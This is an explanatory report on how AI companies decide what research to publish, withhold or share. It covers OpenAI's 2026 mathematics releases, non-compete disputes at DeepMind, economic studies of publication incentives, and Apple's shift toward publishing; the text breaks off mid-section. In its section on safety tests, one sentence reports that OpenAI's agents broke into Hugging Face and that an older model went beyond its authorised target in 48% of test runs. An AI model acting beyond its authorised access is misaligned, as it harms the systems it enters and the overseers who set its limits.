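# AI industry coalitions and the conflict between company secrecy and open publication

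## What an AI company can publish, withhold or share

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) employ many researchers, who run experiments, take measurements, and write software and papers, much as a university department does. University scientists normally publish such work, but company scientists need permission from their employer, which may refuse, delay publication, or allow sharing only with people who have signed a confidentiality agreement. These decisions matter most in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them. Since 2016 many of these companies, including Apple, which is known for its secrecy, have also joined bodies that promise cooperation or responsible conduct, and some of the promises concern what members reveal.

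Disclosure here means any release of information about AI work to people outside the company, whether to everyone or to a few. Publication means disclosure that anyone can read, such as a paper, a technical report or released code.

### The items and the audiences

An AI project produces several kinds of material, and a company can decide separately whether to publish, withhold or share each one. Results are the findings, such as a test score, a training technique that worked or a theorem. Methods are how the researchers reached them, including the model's design, the training recipe, the prompts (instructions typed into the model), the computing power used and the attempts that failed. Code is the software that trains, runs or tests a model. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from.

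A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, often hundreds of billions of them, and in practice they are the model. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without asking the developer. A model has open weights when the company releases them to everyone, even if it does not release the training data or code. Many companies instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model through a website or a programming interface (API).

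The last two items are safety tests and incident reports. The tests measure whether a model can, for instance, help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it stays within its instructions. The reports describe what went wrong in testing or in use. A company can treat parts of one item differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a new test that the company built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Those figures are public, but a scientist who wanted to repeat the comparison would also need the test tasks.

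The narrowest audience is the company's own staff, and often only the team concerned. The next is selected partners, such as customers with early access, outside testers, academic collaborators and advisers. Companies that belong to a coalition can share information confidentially with the other members (member-only sharing). Governments may receive models or test results that nobody else outside the company sees. The widest audience is the public, which includes every competitor.

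Seven items and five audiences make thirty-five separate decisions, and a company must also decide how much detail to give and when. "Open" and "closed" are therefore poor descriptions of a company. One developer may release a model's weights but say little about its training data, while another withholds the weights and publishes a long account of its safety tests. The audience for an item can also change within weeks. At the start of August 2026, Astra was an internal model. In September, OpenAI gave access first to a limited set of organisations and then, over several days, to paying ChatGPT users and to developers through the API, without making the model's weights widely available.

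### How AI research reaches the public

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the largest of which are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Anonymous reviewers from the same field judge each submitted paper, and a decision takes months. In the meantime, most authors post a preprint, a version not yet reviewed, on a public server such as arXiv, where other researchers can read and use it the same week.

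Companies also publish technical reports and system cards. A technical report looks like a scientific paper, usually accompanies a new model and appears on the company's website. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes data and training, use of the model inside the company, abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, safeguards, and an analysis of who might misuse the model and how. Reviewers can reject a conference paper that omits the details needed to judge it, but the company decides how much detail is enough in a technical report or system card, unless a law or contract requires more.

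### What makes information a trade secret

The law usually supports a company that withholds information. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily find it out by proper means. A European Union directive of the same year uses nearly the same test. Training recipes, code, data sets and weights can qualify. So can a record of failed experiments, since it would save a rival the cost of repeating them.

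A company can show a method to five coalition partners under a confidentiality agreement and keep its trade secret protection, but posting the method online ends that protection permanently because the method is no longer secret. The law does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently, or from working it out by taking apart a product it has lawfully bought. A patent instead gives the inventor an exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, generally twenty years from the application date, in return for publishing it.

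### A worked example: OpenAI's mathematics results of 2026

A company can publish a model's results without releasing the model. During 2026, for example, OpenAI used unreleased models to solve a long series of open problems in mathematics, and it published the solutions but not the models.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It published the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians who had checked it, and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem). On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from the still unreleased Astra. According to Quartz (2026), the release consisted of a 249-page manuscript and files in Lean,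 a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, all under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model that produced it was newer than Astra and, by OpenAI's account, considerably stronger. Journalists heard of the result on a press call before anyone outside the company could read the argument, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a fair number of figures about the method. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model working together) found the proof in about 88 hours, using roughly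 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

The same account shows that even a rumour can influence a competitor's research. OpenAI began the effort on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour came from the work of Levent Alpöge, an employee of the rival company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had solved a related problem about a simpler set of equations. No method had leaked, but the idea that a solution might exist helped persuade OpenAI to commit thousands of agents. After finishing its own proof, OpenAI offered to show the two men all its prompts, and later the proof, before publication. At the time, it was not willing to show the prompts to anyone else.

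OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The table lists what it contained, based on that announcement and the count that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) made four days later in *On mass-produced math*.

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 | Widest audience |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 722 papers on 372 problems | Public |
| Machine-checkable proofs | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results | Public |
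| Prompts and reasoning | Prompts and a summary of the reasoning for ten results | Public |
| Computing power | An average per result: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Public |
| Failed attempts | The number of problems tried, about 4,000 | Public |
| Training data | None | Internal |
| The model | Neither weights nor access; OpenAI said it was working towards a release | Internal |

An outside mathematician can check much of the work using the public items. She can download a Lean file and run the check on her own machine, and Lean will accept the proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the permitted axioms. She then has to read the formal statement to see that it expresses the problem she had in mind, which is sometimes quick. One October paper proves that the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where nobody had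 been able to rule them out before. Its formal statement takes nine lines and relies on a definition from Lean's shared public library. Leech and colleagues pointed to an outside replication of the check. Mathematicians have to check papers without a Lean proof by reading the argument themselves. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for work at this level.

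She can also build on the results. On 4 December an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that some space matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the computer-checked Lean proof establishes one such space, which is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim that infinitely many exist rests on the written papers. The lead paper reaches its conclusion by a different route, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped invent. Within a day of the release, Morrison had opened a public repository with a plan for a Lean proof of that route too, and invited others to join in (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026).

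Without access to the model, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the discovery, test how often the model solves the same problem, or learn how much the human prompting contributed. When the August results appeared, the programmer Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had given the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much without finding one. The October release did give a total, which puts the success rate at about 9% (372 out of about 4,000). Leech and colleagues compared this with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The later problems may have been harder, or the runs shorter, but outsiders cannot test either explanation.

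OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before it was released. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The Lean proof certifies that the theorem is true, but it does not show where the ideas came from. Outsiders could investigate that only with access to the training data.

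On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI reported more than 100 solved problems but did not yet release the solutions. It said it was taking advice on how to communicate such results. Its advisers were nine mathematicians, unpaid and independent of the company, who called themselves AGMAI after the group's initials. As an audience, they fell somewhere between staff and the public. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members accepted "the obvious confidentiality requirements" and were otherwise free to speak in public and consult anyone they liked.

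A week later AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). For work that a human mathematician fully understands, the group recommended the discipline's usual course of a preprint, peer review at a journal and talks to colleagues. For proofs that nobody yet understands, it asked the company to publish with each result the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. It said the papers should go into a repository that no AI company controls. It also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

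OpenAI said that it drew on this advice, and the October release partly supports that claim. It included the number of problems attempted, which was missing in August, and gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten of the 372 results. OpenAI put the papers in its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub while it looked for a community-hosted alternative. The request to stop using closed models had no visible effect, since the December papers again came from an unnamed internal model. Outside pressure seems to have led OpenAI to make the easier changes, but not to open its model.

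### Where industry coalitions come in

AGMAI advises companies but has no company members. An industry coalition is a standing body or joint pledge through which several AI companies act together. Some coalitions sponsor research or pass warnings between members, some write rules, and some are only signed pledges.

A company that joins an AI industry coalition still holds the same results, methods, code, data, model weights, safety tests and incident reports. Membership may lead it to share some of them more widely than it would have chosen to alone, either with the public or only with other members.

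## Why companies keep research secret and why researchers want to publish

Companies usually withhold AI research for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both. The commercial reasons are older and apply to any firm that employs scientists. Scientists often have their own reasons to publish, and a company that ignores those reasons may have to pay more to hire and keep staff.

### The commercial argument for secrecy

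The commercial argument for secrecy assumes that a company's research produces valuable knowledge, that rivals could use it, that secrecy keeps it from them, and that the lead this protects outweighs the drawbacks of secrecy. If any of these assumptions is false for a given piece of work, the company has no commercial reason to withhold it.

Some AI research has clear commercial value, such as a training method that saves its owner money by reducing the computing power needed for every later model. But research departments also produce a lot of work with no commercial use, and even useful findings can go out of date. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) studied American manufacturing firms and found that a firm later published more when its patents cited its own papers from about the previous five years. Citations to its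 older papers had no such association. This fits the view that managers pay for science mainly for its recent findings.

Rivals can often use the research a company publishes. In the 1970s researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center made discoveries that Xerox failed to turn into products, and many of these reached Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox did profit from the laser printer, which was close to its main business, and Arora and colleagues note that such inventions paid for the centre, at least for a time. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a model design that OpenAI then used to build its GPT models. Using such a paper takes skilled engineers and a great deal of computing power, but Google's main rivals have both.

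Secrecy is less certain to keep knowledge from rivals. Other researchers may make the same discovery independently, and people sometimes leak the model itself. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called Llama and offered its weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. About a week later the weights had leaked to the public, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026). Even a rumour can help a competitor, as one did when OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

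### Staff who change jobs

Staff moving to other employers is probably the hardest kind of leak to stop. An employee who leaves must not take documents or code, and the law forbids her to pass on her old employer's trade secrets. But she keeps her general skills and remembers which ideas failed, and a court would struggle to distinguish her skills from the secrets.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, loses many people to direct competitors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. In June 2026, Google lost two of its best-known researchers within a day of each other. John Jumper, who shared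 a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI.

DeepMind tries to slow this movement with non-compete clauses, which forbid a former employee to work for a competitor for a set period. It can also use garden leave, in which the employee stays on the payroll but does no work and may not start another job. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025), DeepMind kept some staff out of the industry for months, and some senior researchers for a year on pay. One former employee described a year as "forever in AI". The delay helps DeepMind because what a researcher knows about unreleased models will be out of date by the time she can use it elsewhere, but researchers dislike it because their skills and reputations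 fade in the meantime.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind employees contacted him every week in despair over these terms, and he urged staff not to sign them. By then he was leading AI work at Microsoft, which competes with DeepMind for staff. Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively.

Non-compete clauses do not keep people away from competitors permanently, since 60% of DeepMind's recent leavers went to three of them. The clauses may delay moves, but Zeki's published figures do not show how long each person waited. The figures also cover staff worldwide, including in California, where courts do not enforce non-competes. British law allows non-competes if they are reasonable, and TechRepublic reported that some researchers in Britain were considering moving to California to escape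 them.

That difference may shrink. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Sizov (2026) reported in the Ukrainian-language *Britain plans to abolish non-compete rules that angered AI start-ups* that twenty founders signed it. They had an interest in the change, since they want to hire people whom these contracts restrict. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation on non-competes on 9 October, as James (2026) reported in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*.

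The details of the reform will matter to AI companies. Mondaq's *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses* summarises a November 2025 government paper, which set out options from a complete ban to a time limit. One option would ban non-compete clauses below a certain salary and limit them to three months above it. Senior AI researchers would almost certainly fall in the higher group, so their employers could still hold them back, but for at most three months, a quarter of the longest period reported at DeepMind. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to use more garden leave instead.

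Employers can also restrict what former staff say. In November 2026, DeepMind employees were challenging a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

### What researchers gain by publishing

Finally, the commercial argument assumes that the protected lead outweighs the harm secrecy does, much of which falls on the researchers. In science, the credit for a discovery normally goes to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that a scientist can own only the recognition for having made a discovery, and that she gets it by giving the discovery away. If her employer forbids publication and another group publishes the same result, that group gets the credit, and she may be unable to show that she was first.

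In a 1942 essay, Merton had described the wider ethos of science as four norms. Findings should belong to the scientific community as a whole (communism, in the sense of common ownership). Scientists should judge a claim by the same standards whoever makes it (universalism), and examine the evidence before they accept it (organised scepticism). The institution of science should reward the pursuit of knowledge ahead of private gain (disinterestedness). Company secrecy conflicts directly with common ownership, and it limits organised scepticism because outsiders cannot examine evidence that a company withholds.

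Scientists follow these norms only in part. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who had studied the Apollo moon rocks, many of whom also defended opposite norms, including secrecy. University researchers routinely hide promising work from competitors until the paper is ready, but they normally do publish it because they need publications to get jobs and grants. An AI company may keep a result secret for as long as the result has commercial value.

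Researchers can also take a publication record to their next job. A hiring committee or a rival company can read the papers that carry a researcher's name and see how often other scientists cite them. A researcher who has spent four years on confidential work can give only her job title and a vague description of what she did. Her former colleagues know how good she is, and in a small field that may be enough for a senior person. It helps less if she is junior or wants to return to a university.

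Publication also exposes the work to criticism from people who do not share the team's assumptions or its stake in the result. Colleagues inside a large company can provide some of this criticism, but they may depend on the same code and data and may hesitate to criticise a project that their manager favours. Researchers who want to know whether they are right therefore have a reason to publish besides advancing their careers.

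### What the freedom to publish is worth in pay

If researchers value publication, they should accept lower pay from an employer that allows it. Simply comparing salaries would probably not reveal this trade-off, because the most able scientists can demand both high pay and freedom to publish. Jobs that allow publication may therefore pay more, even if every scientist would give up some pay for that freedom.

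Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares job offers made to the same person. Stern, an economist, collected data on biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had received several offers. If one biologist could earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publication or $80,000 at one that permits it, to use invented figures, her ability could not explain the gap. Stern found that offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when he left out offers from universities. The estimate usually quoted from the study is a discount of roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary. The relationship did not appear reliably when he did not control for differences between individuals, as one would expect if better scientists get offers with both higher pay and more freedom.

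The discount may even understate how much scientists value the freedom to publish. Firms that let their staff publish may also get more useful research from them, and so could afford to pay them more. Stern's comparison measures only the combined effect on pay.

Individual scientists also differ widely from the average. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked how much more an industrial employer would have to pay them if it restricted publishing. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly for their job prospects wanted less compensation than those who published to advance knowledge, probably because money can make up for lost career benefits more easily than for a lost contribution to science. More able and better trained scientists wanted a larger premium, so secrecy may raise pay most for the people an employer most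 wants to hire.

Both studies are about biologists, and AI companies pay far more. Nolan describes salaries closer to those of professional athletes, with shares that can make early employees billionaires. With pay that high, a company can probably get many people who would rather publish to accept secrecy.

Limits on publication may have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep researchers, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. According to Zeki, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. It accounted for 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publication, including a six-month embargo on some papers. Current and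 former staff also blamed low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they were listed. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory suddenly had to build products.

Restrictions on publishing may well have made DeepMind less attractive, but pay and prospects seem to have mattered at least as much. Many of those who left went to OpenAI, which hired 5.7 people for each departure in 2025 and, as Björkegren recounts, has kept most of its weights and training procedures secret since GPT-3. If publication rules had been the main cause, one would expect them to have chosen more open employers.

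### Why companies publish anyway

One reason for a company to publish is to recruit researchers. Candidates can read its papers and see that its researchers study interesting problems and get credit for their work. A company can also offer permission to publish as a job benefit.

Another reason to publish is access to other people's research. University science is free to read, but a company needs its own researchers working on the same problems to understand it quickly and judge what is worth copying. These researchers also hear about unfinished work at conferences and in conversation. They hear more if they have something to offer in return, which is difficult if their company never publishes.

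A company may also want outsiders to build on its work. After the first Llama model leaked, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with weights that anyone could download. Developers made many variants, and in 2024 Meta reported nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. A company can more easily recruit engineers who already know its tools, and it can adopt the improvements they publish. Openness can also hurt rivals that sell access to closed models. Björkegren cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so lower prices for AI models threaten it less than companies that depend on selling them.

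Companies also publish research as marketing. Arora and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms used publications to improve their reputation with investors, customers and regulators. OpenAI published Astra's mathematical results in August 2026, about a month before it began to sell access to the model. Potential customers learned from the results what Astra could do, though OpenAI may also have had other reasons for publishing them.

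A company can get all of these benefits and still keep its training recipe secret. Results alone can impress customers, job candidates look for papers with named authors, and outside developers need code or weights.

### What happens when rivals use a firm's science

Arora and colleagues tested how firms balance the benefits of their research against rivals' gains from it. They followed 3,807 listed American firms from 1980 to 2015, using data on about 800,000 scientific publications. They counted a citation to a firm's paper as internal use if it came from the firm's own patent and as a gain to a rival if it came from another firm's patent, giving the rival's gain more weight the more the two firms' product markets overlapped.

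They began with a simple model of a firm that does research and a rival that does none. The value of the research to the firm is

v = Π(d₀, d₁) − φ(r) × d₀ − γ × r

Here r is the amount of research, and γ is the cost of each unit. The firm and its rival develop new products in amounts d₀ and d₁. Π is the firm's profit in the product market, which falls as the rival develops more, and φ(r) is the firm's cost for each unit of development. More research lowers φ, but the rival also learns from it, develops more, and reduces Π. The firm should keep adding research only while the saving on its own development exceeds the cost of the research plus the profit it loses to the rival.

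As the model predicted, a firm published more than in its other years after its own patents had cited its papers, and less after rivals' patents had cited them. A boom in a field could raise both a firm's research and its rivals' patenting, which would hide part of the effect. To reduce that problem, Arora and colleagues used differences in research tax credits, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the firm's own science. With this method, one more citation from a typical rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more citation from the firm's own patents with about 0.33 more. They do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

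Share prices showed the same pattern. Investors valued a firm's science more highly when the firm used it and less highly when rivals did. This is evidence against the idea that firms publish only for reputation. If they did, investors would welcome citations by rivals, because these would confirm the quality of the work.

Arora and colleagues measure research by counting publications, so a firm that responds to its rivals by doing less research would look the same in their data as one that does as much as before but publishes less of it. They interpret the result mainly as a fall in research, and spending figures offer some support. Research, as distinct from product development, fell from over 31% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to about 20% in 2008. An AI company might instead continue its research, because it needs it to compete, but stop publishing it.

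Rivals' use of company science grew between 1990 and 2015. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), patents were equally likely to cite a firm's own science and a rival's at the start of that period, but twice as likely to cite a rival's by the end. The data end before most of the companies in this report had trained a large language model. Patent citations would probably also miss much of what rivals gain in AI, because researchers can copy a method from a preprint within weeks and never mention it in a patent.

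Arora and colleagues also found that a firm tended to be worth more when its rivals published more. Each firm would therefore like its rivals to publish, but loses when they use what it publishes. If every firm acts on these incentives, all of them may publish less than they would under an agreement that bound them all.

### What investors seem to expect from open models

Björkegren studied whether financial markets react differently to open and closed AI. He measured how US government bond yields moved around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 with open weights and 24 closed, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. Across all the releases, the movements roughly cancelled out.

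The gap between open and closed releases survived most of Björkegren's checks, although the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to tell from the general trend. Neither the model's capability nor how close it was to the best available explained the gap. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI across more of the economy, or they may expect more borrowing, because companies that build their own systems on open models have to pay for the equipment. Björkegren does not choose between these explanations, and he adds that release dates might coincide with other market movements.

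Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they are weak evidence of whether openness is profitable for the company that chooses it. Share prices would be better evidence, but the results are too noisy. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. With 2025 included, the difference for Google and Amazon became slightly positive, and many of the results were not statistically significant. The study also covers only the release of weights, so it cannot show how investors would react if a company published its training methods but kept the model closed.

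### The decision as a calculation

A company can compare what it expects to gain by publishing a paper with what it expects to lose when rivals benefit from it. The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units, where zero means withholding the paper.

| Choice | Benefit of publishing | Cost through rivals' gains | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper of modest use to rivals now | 10 | 6 | +4 |
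| Publish a paper of great use to rivals now | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Publish the paper of great use after six months | 9 | 8 | +1 |

The company publishes the first paper because it gains 4. The second paper would bring the same benefit but cost 30, so the company would rather withhold it than publish it at once. After six months, the company has used the method in its own products and rivals have found part of it for themselves, so the cost drops to 8. The benefit drops only to 9, because the paper still helps with recruitment and reputation, so the company publishes it then and gains 1.

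The company may also be tempted to delay the paper of modest use. If waiting six months cut the paper's cost in the same proportion, from 6 to 1.6, and the benefit again fell to 9, the company would gain 7.4 by waiting and only 4 by publishing now. An embargo meant for a few sensitive papers could therefore spread to many others. The main risk of waiting is that someone else publishes first. If the company would gain nothing in that case, publishing at once would be better only if it put the chance of being beaten at more than about 46%.

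The researcher who wrote the paper would weigh publication differently, because she gets the credit while the company bears nearly all of the loss. Publishing now is worth 10 to her. Publishing in six months is worth at most 9, or nothing if another group publishes first. These values stay the same whether her employer stands to lose 6 or 30. If she owns shares in the company, she also loses a little when a rival gains, which brings her interests somewhat closer to her employer's.

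## Apple's move from silence to selective publication

Between 2015 and 2017, Apple went from publishing no AI research to publishing some, and it joined an AI coalition in the same period. The order of these events gives some evidence on whether the coalition changed Apple's conduct. Apple's later record, up to late 2026, shows what it will publish and what it still withholds.

### Secrecy and recruitment in 2015

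In October 2015, Jack Clark reported in Bloomberg on how secrecy affected Apple's AI work. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were due to present papers at that year's NeurIPS conference, but Apple was not. Apple researchers had attended the previous year but did not say where they worked unless asked, according to excerpts in MacDailyNews (2015). Richard Zemel, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy".

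Apple also kept its own teams apart. According to iPhone in Canada's *Apple’s Secrecy Policy Stifles Artificial Intelligence Development* (2015), managers told researchers to lock their office doors whenever they left, and did not tell teams working on smarter software what similar teams were doing. Apple's researchers therefore missed criticism and ideas from colleagues as well as outsiders. 9to5Mac (2015) mentions Apple Maps as the article's example of what can go wrong under these conditions.

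The academics thought that Apple was also losing recruits because of its secrecy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning at the University of Montreal, said that the strongest people "don't want to go into a closed environment where it's all secret". Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine learning research centre at Berkeley, said that top students cared most about being able to keep publishing and stay in the scientific community, in a passage quoted by the blogger pbokelly (2015) in *Apple's Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development*. A year later Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, said that Apple's closed approach could make it harder to hire the best people, according to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*.

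Bengio and Darrell taught the kind of students Apple wanted to hire, so they were well placed to know what those students preferred. LeCun was recruiting for a competitor and would gain if candidates thought badly of Apple. None of these remarks shows how many people turned Apple down, but they fit the research on young biologists, who on average gave up pay for the freedom to publish. Apple could have paid its researchers more to make up for secrecy, but higher pay would not have given them outside criticism of their work.

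### Permission to publish

In 2016 Apple hired Russ Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as a director of AI research. At the NeurIPS conference in Barcelona that December, he announced that Apple's AI staff could now publish. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes", according to Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016). SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reported that he said the aim was to help Apple attract and keep talented researchers.

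Apple still limited what it shared publicly. At the same conference, Salakhutdinov and his colleagues described the company's current research at an invitation-only meeting. The public learned what they had presented because Quartz reporters obtained the slides, according to TOP500, a website that covers supercomputing.

The first paper appeared online later that month. Reisinger (2016) notes in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* that Ashish Shrivastava and colleagues at Apple had submitted it for review on 15 November. The paper addresses a common problem in training computer vision systems. A program that learns to tell where a person is looking, for example, needs many pictures of eyes, each labelled with the direction of the gaze. Computer graphics can supply correctly labelled pictures, but these look artificial, and a program trained on them often does worse on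 real photographs.

Shrivastava and his colleagues trained one neural network to make the artificial pictures look more realistic, and a second to tell the improved pictures from real photographs. The two networks improved by competing with each other. Training also penalized the first network for changing a picture too much, so that the eye kept looking in the labelled direction. Other researchers could use this method for many tasks, and the paper did not reveal any Apple product. In 2017 the paper won a best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, giving the researchers the kind of recognition they could not get under Apple's earlier policy.

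### Did the Partnership on AI cause the change?

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in AI and promotes public understanding of the technology. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, and the Partnership counted it as a founding member (MacRumors, 2017).

| Date | Event | Time before Apple's formal membership |
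|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Researchers pass on rumours that Apple may soon publish a paper | 15 months |
| September 2016 | The Partnership launches without Apple | 4 months |
| 15 November 2016 | Apple researchers submit their first paper for review | 10 weeks |
| Early December 2016 | Salakhutdinov announces that staff can publish | 7 to 8 weeks |
| Late December 2016 | The paper appears online | About 5 weeks |
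| 27 January 2017 | Apple formally joins | None |

Apple's researchers submitted the paper ten weeks before the company formally joined the Partnership, so joining did not cause it. Managers had presumably approved the submission by mid-November. The research would have taken months, so it may well have begun before the Partnership launched.

In October 2015, AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says* passed on rumours that suggest Apple was considering publication before the Partnership existed. The rumours are weak evidence, because they came from unnamed researchers and Apple published nothing for more than a year afterwards.

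However, Apple had collaborated with the Partnership since before the group launched, according to the Partnership's January 2017 statement. Apple spokesperson Jenny Murphy told TechNewsWorld that the company had contributed to the founding memorandum and tenets but had not been able to formalise its membership in time for the September announcement. Apple's executives were therefore talking to companies that already let their researchers publish, and those conversations could have influenced them before December.

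Apple and the Partnership both had a reason to emphasise this early involvement, since it made Apple look less like a latecomer. According to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*, the other companies had invited Apple from the start. An analyst suggested to TechNewsWorld that Apple may have waited to see whether the members were serious. Even if Murphy's account is accurate, Apple may have influenced the Partnership more than the Partnership influenced Apple, because a company that helps write a coalition's principles can keep out requirements it would refuse to meet.

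The evidence better supports hiring pressure as the main cause. Academics had described the problem more than a year before the announcement, and Salakhutdinov gave recruitment as his reason for publishing. He had an incentive to stress recruitment because he was speaking at a conference full of potential recruits, but that incentive also suggests that Apple wanted to hire them.

The same pressure could explain why Apple joined. Seeing Apple work with the other large AI companies might have reassured job candidates who worried about working in isolation. If so, the Partnership gained a member that was already becoming more open, which is a selection effect. It is unclear from the dates whether membership later encouraged Apple to keep publishing.

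### What Apple has published since

In July 2017 Apple started the *Machine Learning Journal*, a website where its engineers described their work. The first article explained a method for improving synthetic images. Early articles often credited a team, such as the Siri team, so individual engineers could not easily use them to prove what they had done. Apple's conference papers did name individual authors.

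Apple has also released MLX, free software that helps developers run and train models on Apple's chips. In April 2024 Apple released OpenELM, a family of small language models, with their weights and training code. The largest had about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than the leading models of the time.

Outsiders have built on this work. *LLM in a flash*, a paper by Apple researchers, describes how to run a model that is too large for a device's working memory by keeping it in flash storage, which is slower but much larger, and loading only the parts needed at each moment. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes Routide, a system that takes a related approach on an iPhone, running a publicly available model with software from the MLX family. Apple makes most of its money by selling devices, so it can benefit when outsiders make an iPhone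 do more, even if it does not charge for the software.

Apple has also published technical reports on the models in its own products. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes two main models. One has about three billion parameters and runs on the user's device. The other runs on Apple's servers and has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text. Apple gave app developers direct access to the on-device model, so they could send it text and use the answers, but that did not make it an open-weight model.

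### The 2025 dispute over open models

Earlier in 2025, the team that built Apple's models had wanted to go further and release several of them openly. Tilley and Ma of the technology news site The Information described the dispute over the proposed release. The team thought it would demonstrate Apple's technical progress and let outside researchers help improve the models. It would also have exposed how much performance fell when Apple shrank the models to fit on an iPhone.

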